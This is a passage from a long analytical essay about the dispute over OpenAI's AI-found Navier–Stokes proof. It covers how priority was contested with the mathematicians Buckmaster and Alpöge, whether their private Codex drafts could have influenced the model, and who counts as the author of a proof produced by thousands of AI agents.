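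The calls ended badly, and Buckmaster and Bubeck still disagree about what Bubeck meant by a remark about Buckmaster's career. Buckmaster says he warned that he would go public if OpenAI released its result in the way it had proposed, and that Bubeck answered, as Axios quotes it, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. He says he asked why going public would ruin an academic's career, and Bubeck replied that if he didn't want niceness, he didn't have to get it. Bubeck admits to the words about ruining a career, but says Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press and he was asking why anyone would risk a career over them. He says he retracted the remark immediately, and he has since written, "I deeply apologize for this extremely poor choice of words".

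The public record supports Buckmaster on one disputed point, which is how much people contributed. He says the claim of "very little human input" turned out to be wrong during the calls, as Bubeck's colleagues sent in corrections and it emerged that a whole team had tried several approaches, starting with easier problems. OpenAI's announcement describes much the same process. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the team's role to that of a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups". This is more help than giving a model the problem and waiting, though people can reasonably differ over how much it counts.

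Six hours after publishing his account, Buckmaster posted that what the newest models could now do was "a far bigger story" and that he hoped the labs would "set the petty posturing aside".

### Why scientists fight over being first

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic explanation of priority disputes in "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957). He concluded that people in these disputes are defending a norm. He doubted that vanity could be the main cause, because modest people also get into them and bystanders with nothing to gain often join in with great indignation. Scientists value originality above almost everything else, and recognition for it is nearly the only property they can have in a discovery. A mathematician can't charge others for using a published theorem, as an inventor can for a patented machine, and keeps only the acknowledgement of having found it.

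This fits the reaction in September, when Buckmaster thanked the mathematical community for an outpouring of support, most of it presumably from people with no stake in fluid equations. It also helps to explain why he turned down an offer that seemed to promise him fame. Recognition is valuable because it records who did what, so it becomes less valuable to everyone who earned it if a company can assign it to a mathematician who did not prove the theorem.

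Merton's example of generosity is Leonhard Euler, who held back his work on the calculus of variations so that the 23-year-old Joseph-Louis Lagrange could publish first. Lagrange received credit for work he had done himself. OpenAI's proposal that the pair publish their result on the frictionless equations named after Euler a day ahead was a small gesture of the same sort. The proposal for a Navier–Stokes paper by Buckmaster went much further, because it would have given him a leading role in presenting a theorem he had not proved and, by his account, had not seen.

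Merton was writing about scientists whose main reward is the esteem of other scientists. OpenAI, by contrast, said its goal in releasing the result was to report on the progress of its models. It would lose little by giving up the academic accolades and the prize money, as long as everyone knew that its model had found the proof. Both proposals kept that clear. Including an Anthropic employee as an author would have made it less clear, which is a more likely explanation of the difficulty over Alpöge than personal hostility.

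### Why only the first is rewarded

Merton explains why people care about priority, but not why science should give the first discoverer so much more credit than the second. In "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the rule helps distribute researchers sensibly among competing approaches to a problem. Society usually gains little from a second discovery, so a backup approach is worth having mainly in case the most promising one fails, and most of the effort should go to the most promising one.

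A hypothetical example shows how the rule encourages this. Suppose one approach has an 80% chance of success and another has a 40% chance, independently of each other. If science rewarded every success, the stronger approach would offer twice the expected reward of the weaker. Now suppose science rewards only the first success, and each approach is equally likely to be first when both succeed. The stronger approach then offers 0.8 × (1 − 0.4/2) = 0.64 of the reward and the weaker offers 0.4 × (1 − 0.8/2) = 0.24, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. An approach benefits society only if it succeeds and the other fails, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the stronger and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the weaker, a ratio of 6 to 1. Rewarding only the first success therefore matches rewards to usefulness more closely than rewarding every success, though not exactly.

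On this argument OpenAI should have full priority for Navier–Stokes, because its agents produced something nobody else had. The argument gives less support to OpenAI's decision to start. If the rumour had been true, OpenAI would have spent what its executives put at "millions of dollars" on finding a second proof, which is the kind of duplication the priority rule exists to discourage. Altman explained the decision by saying "we were curious if ours could do it too". That is a reason to test a model, and such a test is useful to a company even when the answer already exists, but OpenAI's run added to mathematics only because the rumour was wrong. OpenAI still gets the credit, because the priority rule rewards results regardless of the reasons for pursuing them.

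Strevens's premise that a second discovery adds little is also weaker in mathematics than in the search for a drug, because a second proof can use a different idea or show more about the solution. In the November flow, for instance, the speed stays bounded while the fluid's rate of spin at a single point becomes infinite. The proof also has to correct errors without a force to absorb them, in a flow that amplifies corrections as well as ripples. Alpöge and colleagues choose the starting velocity of each correction so that, to a first approximation, every particle still ends up where it would have been without the correction. They show that only one starting velocity does this, given a bound on the pressure and a time span T of at most 1. The difference between any two candidates would produce displacements for which a certain energy is zero. That energy is at least (1 − T²/2) times the total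 squared speed of the displacements, so the displacements must be zero and the candidates identical. Other mathematicians may be able to reuse this technique even though the main result came second.

Strevens also assumes that researchers choose an approach in advance, knowing roughly what the alternatives are. His account doesn't cover a rival who hears that somebody is close, enters late and finishes within a week. Until recently, a mathematician with a complete proof could spend a month making it readable with little risk of being overtaken, because few others could catch up in that time. Once thousands of AI agents can catch up that quickly, rewarding only whoever finishes first encourages people to publish whatever they have. Buckmaster and Alpöge did so and apologised for it.

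### What the rumour was worth

The idea that hearing of a success reduces the credit for repeating it is old. In 1609 Galileo heard that a Dutchman had made a telescope, and soon built a better one. When a critic belittled this achievement, Galileo replied in *The Assayer* (1623) that he might never have thought about the problem without the news, but that the news had not made the invention any easier.

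Galileo conceded too little, because knowing that a problem has a solution helps people to persist and to decide that the search is worth funding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search costs $5 million and that success is worth $100 million to a company. At a 2% chance of success the search loses money on average, and at 10% it makes money. A credible rumour can raise the company's estimate from 2% to 10% without containing any mathematics. In a post on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison compares the case with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy had observed that a rumour of a bug is now enough for somebody to find it with AI agents. The comparison works well for the decision to search but less well for the search itself, because a rumoured bug is really there and a rumour that names the software narrows down where to look.

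The Navier–Stokes rumour was false. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, spent a weekend tracing it and found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could name a source outside the company. The number of problems supposedly solved changed from one to two, and one version named a different Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture. Glazer eventually heard that in the original version Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and Hodge "true". For Navier–Stokes, that would mean fluids always stay smooth, the opposite of what OpenAI's agents later proved. Someone who acted on that version would have learned that AI could solve the problem, but would have looked for the wrong answer.

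OpenAI's account of its search fits a vague rumour of this kind. The company says it tried every open Millennium problem and had separate groups of agents work on the Navier–Stokes statements for smoothness, (A) and (B), and for breakdown, (C) and (D). It moved its resources to Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved Euler. If this account is accurate, the rumour explains why OpenAI started on 1 September, and the Euler proof explains why it later concentrated on Navier–Stokes.

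Buckmaster also suspected that OpenAI knew which route he and Alpöge were taking. He says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. The two had quietly chosen to pursue breakdown with a smooth force, he knew of almost nobody else working on it, and he did not believe that a model given only the problem statement would arrive there in a few days. The choice of route is weak evidence, though, because anyone who covers all four of Clay's statements will try it. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, defended OpenAI against the charge of training on the pair's drafts, but wrote that the company had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". OpenAI has not said this. Bubeck says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics, but they would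 not have needed expertise to pass on a one-line hint.

How much credit OpenAI loses depends on which of these accounts is right. If its researchers heard only that somebody had solved the problem, they have full priority for Navier–Stokes, because the rumour contained no part of the proof. They should still get somewhat less praise, because choosing a problem when it can be solved is a real research skill, and here OpenAI relied partly on other people's judgement. Being first is also less impressive because OpenAI started when it did in response to the rumour. Alex Gerko, a financier who funds a prize for AI mathematics, thought the same result was only a few months away on consumer hardware. OpenAI gave Alpöge and Buckmaster most of the acknowledgement that this kind of help deserves when it said openly that a rumour about them had set off its effort.

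A hint about the method, by contrast, would oblige OpenAI to acknowledge the pair in the manuscript, since mathematicians are expected to thank anyone who gives them a useful idea in conversation, even if they do all the remaining work themselves. OpenAI would still have priority for the theorem. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. The earliest ones, from before its agents had solved Euler, would show whether anybody had suggested building the flow in layers.

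## Whether unpublished drafts reached OpenAI's model

Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts contained whole arguments, whereas a rumour could have given OpenAI at most a hint about the method. Buckmaster says the pair put all of their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product, throughout the project. Scientific American reports that they thought these sessions were private. On the calls of 6 September, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the sessions or given it access to them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He added that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts.

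### OpenAI's two statements

On 8 September OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the pair's work before its release, and had not accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" (records without names or account details) had helped improve its models, but thought this was unlikely.

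Its executives' denials that day were narrower. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. Howlett quotes Bubeck as saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Both remarks are about the search in September and don't cover what the model might have learned in training.

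The next evening, OpenAI went further in a statement to The New York Times. The company "categorically" denied that any prompt Buckmaster had given Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, through training or otherwise. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reproduces the statement.

The two months before that statement began in early July and include the breakthrough of 15 August, so if OpenAI is right, its model can't have learned the pair's Euler proof from Buckmaster's prompts. But they leave out most of a collaboration that had lasted about a year, including the earlier months when the pair worked through the literature and improved partial results. OpenAI also didn't mention any sessions of Alpöge's, and "prompts" may or may not include draft files that Codex opened while it worked. OpenAI's first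 statement still applies to all of this material.

The statement as quoted gives no reason for its certainty. One likely reason is that no new user data went into training after a cut-off date. Neither statement mentions an outside audit.

### If a person or an agent read the drafts

The simplest way Buckmaster's ideas could have reached OpenAI's model is that someone at the company opened his sessions. A company that stores customers' conversations can log every time an employee or a program opens one. If the logs showed that a member of the Navier–Stokes team had opened Buckmaster's sessions in early September, that would almost settle the matter. If they showed no such access, that would be weaker evidence that the ideas didn't reach the team, because an employee could have seen a copy in storage the logs don't cover, or heard about the contents from a colleague who had a legitimate reason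 to look.

An agent could also have retrieved the drafts, but it would have needed access to the company's customer records because the drafts weren't on the public internet. OpenAI says it monitored the agents and kept them isolated. A complete record of the files and pages they opened would test this, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned before the search began.

OpenAI also used Codex during the search, to combine the most useful findings from different groups of agents. This isn't evidence of a leak, because Codex works on the material its current user gives it, and using the same product doesn't let customers see each other's files.

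A rumour would leave traces in emails, chat messages and people's memories. OpenAI's internal messages from the first days of September could show that somebody passed on a hint, but they couldn't rule out that somebody did so in person.

### If the model trained on them

A company can train a model on conversations by teaching it to predict the text word by word, after which the model may be able to repeat parts of it. The company can also turn a user's problem into an exercise and reward the model for solving it. The model might then acquire a technique without being able to repeat a sentence of the draft. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* calls this "distilled capability". It is the hardest kind of influence to detect, and OpenAI's phrase about de-identified data seems to allow for it.

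Whether OpenAI's policies allowed it to train on the drafts depends on Buckmaster's account type and settings. According to Axios, OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while users of personal accounts have to opt out. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that personal users of Codex also have to opt out, and that OpenAI excludes data sent through its programming interface by default. Buckmaster says he paid a large OpenAI bill from his research funds, which fits either kind of account. If OpenAI's defaults excluded his data, training on the drafts would have violated its own policy. An opt-out is less conclusive, because it applies only to new conversations, and OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user rates one of the answers.

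The published training dates don't rule out the drafts. OpenAI says that it began training the internal model on 28 August and moved its agents to a further-trained version during the search, both after the pair's breakthrough. To narrow the question, the company would need to give the date of the newest user data in the training set, both for the internal model and for any older model whose answers were used to train it. A draft written after these dates can't have influenced the model through training, but an earlier one might have.

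OpenAI could also search its training data for the drafts. In 2025 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released OLMoTrace, which takes a language model's answer and finds passages in the model's training data that match parts of the answer word for word. It searches trillions of words within seconds. OLMoTrace relies on training data that the models' developers published, but OpenAI could build the same tool for its own data. A match would show that the training data included a passage, though not that the passage contributed to the proof. Finding no match would not rule out that the data included a paraphrase of a draft or an exercise based on one.

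Removing names protects users' privacy, but it may also erase the record needed to credit the pair. It makes this search harder because nobody can then look up Buckmaster's records by account. The search is still possible, because an unusual formula can identify its author's work without a name.

Other methods try to measure influence directly. Training on a document shifts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in some direction. The document gets a high score for an answer if that direction is similar to one that would make the answer more likely. In its simplest form, the score is the dot product of the two directions. Tyler Chang and colleagues applied a refined version to a model with 8 billion parameters in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). Their method was better than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that affected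 the model's answers, but worse at finding passages that stated a given fact. The document that contains an idea is therefore not always the one that led the model to use it.

With the Navier–Stokes proof, it isn't even clear which answer to trace. The decisive idea may have first appeared in one agent's work days before the final manuscript. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 48,000 for each of their 2.7 million messages. Most of their work therefore probably never appeared in a message, so searching only the messages could miss where the idea arose.

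Outsiders can sometimes test whether a document was in a model's training data by checking whether the model predicts its text unusually well. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried a strong form of this test on models of up to a billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, the test scored below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outsider would also need access to OpenAI's internal model to test for the drafts.

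The most direct experiment would be to retrain the model without the pair's data and repeat the search. If the new model also found a proof, the drafts would not have been necessary. A single failure would show little, since a model that succeeds half the time fails even three times in a row one time in eight. Each attempt would cost millions of dollars on top of the training. A success would still leave the question of credit open, because authors owe acknowledgement for ideas that helped them, whether or not they needed them.

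### What the proofs themselves can show

Comparing the proofs is the only test that doesn't depend on OpenAI's records. Once Altman could see the pair's work, he wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". This is largely right for Navier–Stokes, where the proofs use different mechanisms. Both Euler proofs use a cascade, so Bubeck's claim, as reported by Howlett, that the model had used totally different means for Euler is too strong.

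The shared cascade is poor evidence of copying, however, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the idea and the agents could read their papers. A shared unpublished detail, such as an arbitrary constant or a mistake, would be much better evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before anyone compares the texts there is a 5% chance that the drafts influenced the proof. If a general similarity is twice as likely when the drafts influenced the proof as when they didn't, finding one raises the chance to about 10%. If an odd shared constant is fifty times as likely, finding one raises the chance to about 72%. Buckmaster and Alpöge can look for such details because they have their own drafts and OpenAI has published both manuscripts.

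Alpöge's remark that OpenAI's proof resembled an unpublished Euler proof of theirs is the closest thing so far to evidence that drafts reached the model. The resemblance would be strong evidence only if it involved something unpublished, and the waves his pun refers to had long been in the literature. Finding no match wouldn't prove independence either, because a model can learn a technique from one argument and use it in a very different one.

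### Andreas Thom's complaint

The Navier–Stokes announcement revived an earlier complaint from Andreas Thom, a group theorist at the Dresden University of Technology. On 1 August OpenAI had announced ten results by its model Astra, including the discovery of a group that is not "sofic". Whether such a group exists had been an open question for about 27 years, and it arose from Mikhail Gromov's work. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes.

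Thom had published related work with Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest. Their approach was to design a group for which any such imitation would produce an expander (a sparse but very well-connected network) with a structure that expanders can't have. In the months before the announcement, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had discussed extensions of this work with ChatGPT. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, relays a post that attributes the complaint to both Thom and Kun, but the emails and posts that The CyberSec Guru quotes are Thom's.

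Thom asked Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, whether the conversations had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." After reading OpenAI's more careful wording about Buckmaster and Alpöge, Thom objected that the company was now making a distinction it had not made in its answer to him. He called that answer "plainly dishonest" and asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for it. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on 10 September that the company had not publicly addressed his posts.

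Thom offers two reasons for suspicion. He did not switch off training on his conversations until 29 June, so earlier ones may have been available for training. He was also surprised that Astra took his route, because most specialists thought an approach through quantum games more promising. Buckmaster makes a similar argument about the smooth force.

Published work explains Astra's choice fairly well, though. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper that Thom co-wrote. A model that can try many approaches has less reason than a mathematician to avoid an unfashionable one. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge, who criticised OpenAI's publicity, thought its mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper.

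Thom's complaint about the reply is stronger than his suspicion about the proof. He asked two questions and got one categorical answer with no explanation. Sellke may have had good reason for that answer, such as knowing that Astra's training data excluded the conversations. He may also have been careless, which would be less serious than dishonesty. OpenAI could clear this up by stating what Sellke had checked. Willison says he once asked someone at OpenAI how the company keeps models from repeating users' secrets, and similarly learned that it takes great pains to prevent this but not how.

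### Who has to prove what

OpenAI has the logs, the training data and the model, so requiring Buckmaster and Alpöge alone to prove that it used their drafts would protect the company even if it had. As the manuscript's author, OpenAI is also responsible for identifying its sources. Searching the training data for a few known drafts would probably cost much less than the search for the Navier–Stokes proof did.

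But OpenAI can't prove that the drafts had no influence. If it had to do so before receiving credit, it would never receive any for this or any other theorem, because anyone who had discussed a famous problem with ChatGPT could make the same demand. Joseph Perla, head of the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that all the labs read users' chats and copy their ideas "every day", but Smithsonian Magazine quotes no evidence from him. Popular AI found no proof that the pair's private work had trained the model.

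Mathematicians already deal with a similar problem in peer review. A referee reads unpublished papers in confidence and may be working on the same question. If the referee publishes something close, colleagues expect the referee to explain what they had seen and when, but don't presume theft. OpenAI should have the same duty to explain. It could publish the cut-off date for user data, say whether it has searched for the drafts and, with the pair's permission, report the settings on their accounts. Anyone who accuses it of using the drafts should still have to produce evidence.

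Until such evidence appears, OpenAI keeps authorship of its proofs and priority for Navier–Stokes. It doesn't have to name the drafts as a source, because nobody has established that they were one. But its claim to have worked independently is only its own testimony, which is more convincing for Navier–Stokes, where the mechanism is different, than for Euler.

If somebody later shows that the drafts helped, Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve at least an acknowledgment, even if OpenAI's terms allowed training on the drafts. Mathematicians are free to use ideas from a public lecture, but they still thank the speaker. Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve more credit than that if the drafts had supplied a decisive step.

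## Authorship: the model, its agents and the people who ran them

On the evidence so far, OpenAI is the author of its proof. But OpenAI has thousands of employees, and a model did most of the mathematics. Whether any person or machine should share the authorship depends on what each contributed.

### How OpenAI made the proof

OpenAI's researchers chose the problems. On 1 September they set the internal model to work on every open Millennium problem, a few other important questions and some "easier" ones, including the Euler equations without a force. According to OpenAI, they divided the agents into groups, gave the groups different versions of each problem and let agents within a group exchange messages. The agents could also run code. Buckmaster says the staff had used Codex to write even the prompt they showed him.

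Once nearly 100 agents had solved the Euler problem, the researchers moved other agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they had Codex collect the most useful findings from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

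OpenAI counts the 88 hours from the launch of its first agents, so 10,000 agents did not necessarily work on Navier–Stokes for all of that time. The Euler search alone lasted about 50 hours, so the agents had the Euler proof to build on for at most about 38 hours.

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them. Nobody at OpenAI can have followed the whole search, so the researchers must have relied on summaries such as those Codex made for them. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already on sale. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Bubeck gave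 Quanta Magazine a similar estimate of several million dollars, although the internal model's real cost may be quite different.

GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who wrote the 165-page manuscript. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people worked with the model that had found the proofs to prepare the manuscripts for the ten August results. Something similar probably happened in September. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him on 6 September that the proof was about 100 pages long, so the text apparently grew by about 65 pages in two days. A team without research-level expertise in fluid dynamics could hardly have written that much by hand, so a model presumably drafted most of the manuscript.

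| Step | Who did it | What the announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problems | OpenAI's researchers | Their names and number |
| Writing the prompts | Researchers, with help from Codex | The wording |
| Finding the argument | Agents running at least two versions of the internal model | Which group had which idea |
| Passing ideas between groups | Researchers, using Codex | What they passed on and what they dropped |
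| Writing the proof in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | Whether people helped |
| Writing the manuscript | Not stated | Who drafted, edited and approved it |

OpenAI disclosed more about a later batch of results. In October, it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted.

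### "OpenAI" as the only author

OpenAI's manuscript on Navier–Stokes and its companion on Euler both have only "OPENAI" in the byline. The anonymous Belgian researcher who wrote *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* objects that readers can't separate the origin of the strategy, the contributions of OpenAI's staff and the role of its agents. The researcher points out that somebody chose the problem, decided which routes to explore, organised the agents, selected from their output, checked for errors and settled the final form of the theorem. OpenAI's announcement attributes some of these tasks to its researchers as a group, but none to a named person.

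The byline, "OpenAI", is also ambiguous. If it means the researchers, it credits them with an argument they say they could not meaningfully contribute to. If it means the model, it names the model's maker instead of the model. It may mean only that the company owns the text and takes responsibility for it, which does not identify who had the ideas. A mathematician stuck on part of a proof would normally write to the author, but this manuscript names no person to contact.

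Collective bylines have respectable precedents. In May, OpenAI put only its own name on an earlier proof. A post on Computational Complexity (2026) compared this with the Higgs boson paper by the ATLAS Collaboration, a group of particle physicists, which also has one collective name at the top but lists nearly three thousand authors at the end. The post concluded that if OpenAI published the proof formally, it should list everyone who worked on the model and include at least one corresponding author to handle legal questions.

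The Polymath project is a closer parallel from mathematics. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help prove a theorem in the comments of his blog. The participants published the result under a joint pseudonym, D. H. J. Polymath, but anyone could read the comments and see who had suggested what. OpenAI has a comparable record in its agents' messages but has kept them private.

OpenAI gave a principled reason in August for leaving people's names off the papers, arguing that naming people as authors of a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would mislead readers about what the system had done and about what counts as real human work. It took responsibility for the papers' correctness but attributed the arguments to the model. The newsletter Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* objected that this contradicts the position on human authorship in the *Leiden Declaration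 on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which OpenAI had cited one sentence earlier. The newsletter also ran the passage through an AI-text detector, which classified the sentence about authorship as machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and the sentence could be right even if a machine wrote it.

OpenAI has a good reason not to credit its staff with the vortex, but that reason doesn't justify hiding what they did do. "Generated entirely" also describes the Navier–Stokes proof less accurately than it may have described the August results, because people redirected the Navier–Stokes search and carried ideas from group to group.

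### What the rules require of an author

The best-known definition of authorship comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for the whole work. Someone who only raised the money, supervised the group or helped with the writing doesn't qualify. A large group may publish under a collective name, but it must identify the members who meet the conditions.

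Mathematicians have less detailed rules with much the same content. Under the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, each co-author should have contributed significantly to the research, and all should accept joint responsibility for the paper. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a statement by an independent advisory group that OpenAI has consulted, describes a more demanding norm, under which authors should also understand the argument and have verified it themselves.

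In 2023, after several papers listed ChatGPT as an author, editors and publishers excluded AI systems from authorship. The ICMJE excludes them because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The preprint server arXiv tells authors not to list AI tools and holds each person who signs a paper responsible for all its contents, however those were produced. Springer Nature, which publishes *Inventiones mathematicae*, one of the leading mathematics journals, also cites accountability. All four expect authors to disclose in the paper any significant use of AI.

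These rules exclude an AI system from authorship even if it contributed substantially, because somebody has to be able to investigate complaints after publication and correct or withdraw the paper.

Authors who die before publication can't do these things either, and journals still print their names, but the surviving co-authors answer for the paper. A better objection is that a model might be able to explain its proof on request, perhaps more fully than the people who ran it. Michael Bussmann, commenting on Peter Woit's blog post about the affair, imagines a model that cites its predecessors, describes its train of thought and discusses its paper with scientists. He asks why mathematicians should then demand more of it than of each other. Such a model would be very useful to readers, but it would have no reputation to lose if its explanation were wrong, and its owner could switch it off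 or replace it at any time.

### Who meets the conditions

The model easily passes the test of substantial contribution, because it found the argument, but it fails the test of accountability. It is also hard to say exactly what the author would be. At least two versions of the internal model worked on the proof, Codex sorted the findings, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version. The 10,000 agents ran the same model and differed mainly in their instructions and in what they had read and written so far, so naming each one as an author, as if they were 10,000 mathematicians, would make little sense.

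Besides providing money and supervision, the researchers who ran the agents noticed that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, gave the agents that proof and passed useful findings between groups. In a medical journal this might count as contributing to the design of the work, but mathematicians tend to be stricter. A doctoral supervisor who suggests a problem and points the student to a useful paper normally receives thanks, and becomes a co-author only by supplying part of the argument. By that standard the researchers deserve a prominent acknowledgement. Anyone who worked out a missing step or wrote a substantial part of the manuscript would have a claim to authorship, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone did.

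Other employees built and trained the model. Particle physicists credit the people who build a detector as authors of the discoveries made with it, which is why the ATLAS author list is so long. Mathematicians have no such custom and don't list the developers of a computer algebra system as authors of every paper that uses it. The physicists' rule also makes more sense for a detector, which is designed to answer a few specific questions. OpenAI's engineers can take credit for the model itself, but it is a general-purpose model, so the physicists' rule would make them authors of everything it produces.

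Computational Complexity's post also considers the mathematicians whose papers were in the training data, and would not list them as authors even if that were possible. Authors cite the people whose work they rely on. The remaining candidate is OpenAI, which contributed no ideas beyond those of its staff and its model but can answer for the text. It added the missing references to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa within two days, so the promise of responsibility had some substance. But its August promise covered only correctness, the one thing a Lean check already verifies. Readers also need someone to answer for the citations and exposition. After the August release, Scientific American judged that the company's newest chatbot lagged far behind humans in academic rigour.

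Under ordinary rules, then, the proof has no fully qualified author, because the model that produced it cannot answer for it and the company, which can, contributed little to it. This problem doesn't arise for most papers, because the people who find a proof also sign it.

### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm anticipated a case like this in "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021). They start from the older worry about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame. They argue that automation also produces good results that are nobody's achievement. In their account, how much a person has achieved depends on the value of the result, how far the person's own competence brought it about, how much effort or sacrifice it required of them, and whether they took it on voluntarily.

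The Navier–Stokes proof is very valuable, and the researchers chose freely to pursue it. But their skill in running agents explains only a small part of why the proof works, and their five days of effort were tiny compared with the decades that specialists had put into the problem. The company paid the millions of dollars it cost. So the value of the theorem is far greater than any individual's achievement in producing it.

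One reply is that the achievement now belongs to the people who built the model. Buckmaster called the use of AI in his own work with Alpöge a "Deep Blue-Kasparov moment", after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane shared a $100,000 prize for creating Deep Blue, a remarkable achievement even though they couldn't play chess like Kasparov. OpenAI's engineers achieved something similar by building the internal model. They deserve admiration for that, but it doesn't make any of them the person who worked out how to keep the force smooth.

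The achievement may instead belong to the model, which has the competence that the researchers lacked. It is much less clear whether the model made an effort or took on the problem voluntarily, because its agents worked on what OpenAI's staff assigned them and stopped when the staff stopped them. People can admire the proof without settling this, as they admire a beautiful chess game between two computers.

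### Less credit than blame

Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, extend the argument in "Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry" (2023). They argue that someone who uses AI to produce something good earns less credit than if they had made it unaided, because credit depends on skill and effort. But the same person can be fully to blame for a bad result, because blame requires only that they were careless or should have known better.

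The references in the Navier–Stokes manuscript illustrate the asymmetry. OpenAI's staff deserve little credit for the pulses that rescue the construction, because the agents found them and the staff could not have done so. The staff deserve most of the blame for leaving out the two Spanish mathematicians, even if a model compiled the bibliography, because they decided to publish it and could have compared its sixteen references with the recent literature. This division is fair because the credit and the blame are for different acts.

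The original argument concerns ordinary users, but OpenAI also made the tool, and people seem to think that such earlier work matters. In "Credit and blame for AI-generated content" (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues asked about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge somebody who had used a language model. They generally gave the user more credit for a good result if the user had adapted the model to their own earlier writing than if it was a standard one, but the kind of model made little difference to the blame for a bad result. By analogy, OpenAI deserves more credit than a subscriber who typed the same prompts would. The analogy is imperfect because the adapted models in the experiment drew on the user's own work, while the material on fluids used to train OpenAI's model came mainly from other people.

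### Naming what the AI did

Even if nobody can be a full author, a paper can state who did what. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, defends AI-assisted mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He sees no reason for the public to prefer a purely human solution, but accepts that a human proof can have extra value as a human achievement, like a handcrafted product. Readers can recognise that value only if mathematicians disclose what the AI contributed. Without that disclosure, a hiring committee couldn't tell a candidate's own ideas from a model's.

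Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, wants anyone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem to follow a standard from experimental science and explain their method in detail, including the prompts, agents and training data. Others could then learn the method, and the profession could treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that needed original human insight. A commenter named Andrew replied that nobody asks mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable, and that some have their best idea while putting out the bins. This is a fair objection to demanding a full explanation of how the model thought, but not to demanding a list of contributors, which mathematicians already supply when they sign their papers.

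Honest disclosure matters more because a mathematician who wants a job may understate how much a model did, while a company that sells models gains by understating how much people did. Deane, another of Woit's commenters, made the latter complaint about OpenAI. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge, which mentioned "very little human input", leaned toward understating the human role. Readers therefore can't rely on either side's description alone, which is a reason to publish the prompts and some of the agents' messages with it.

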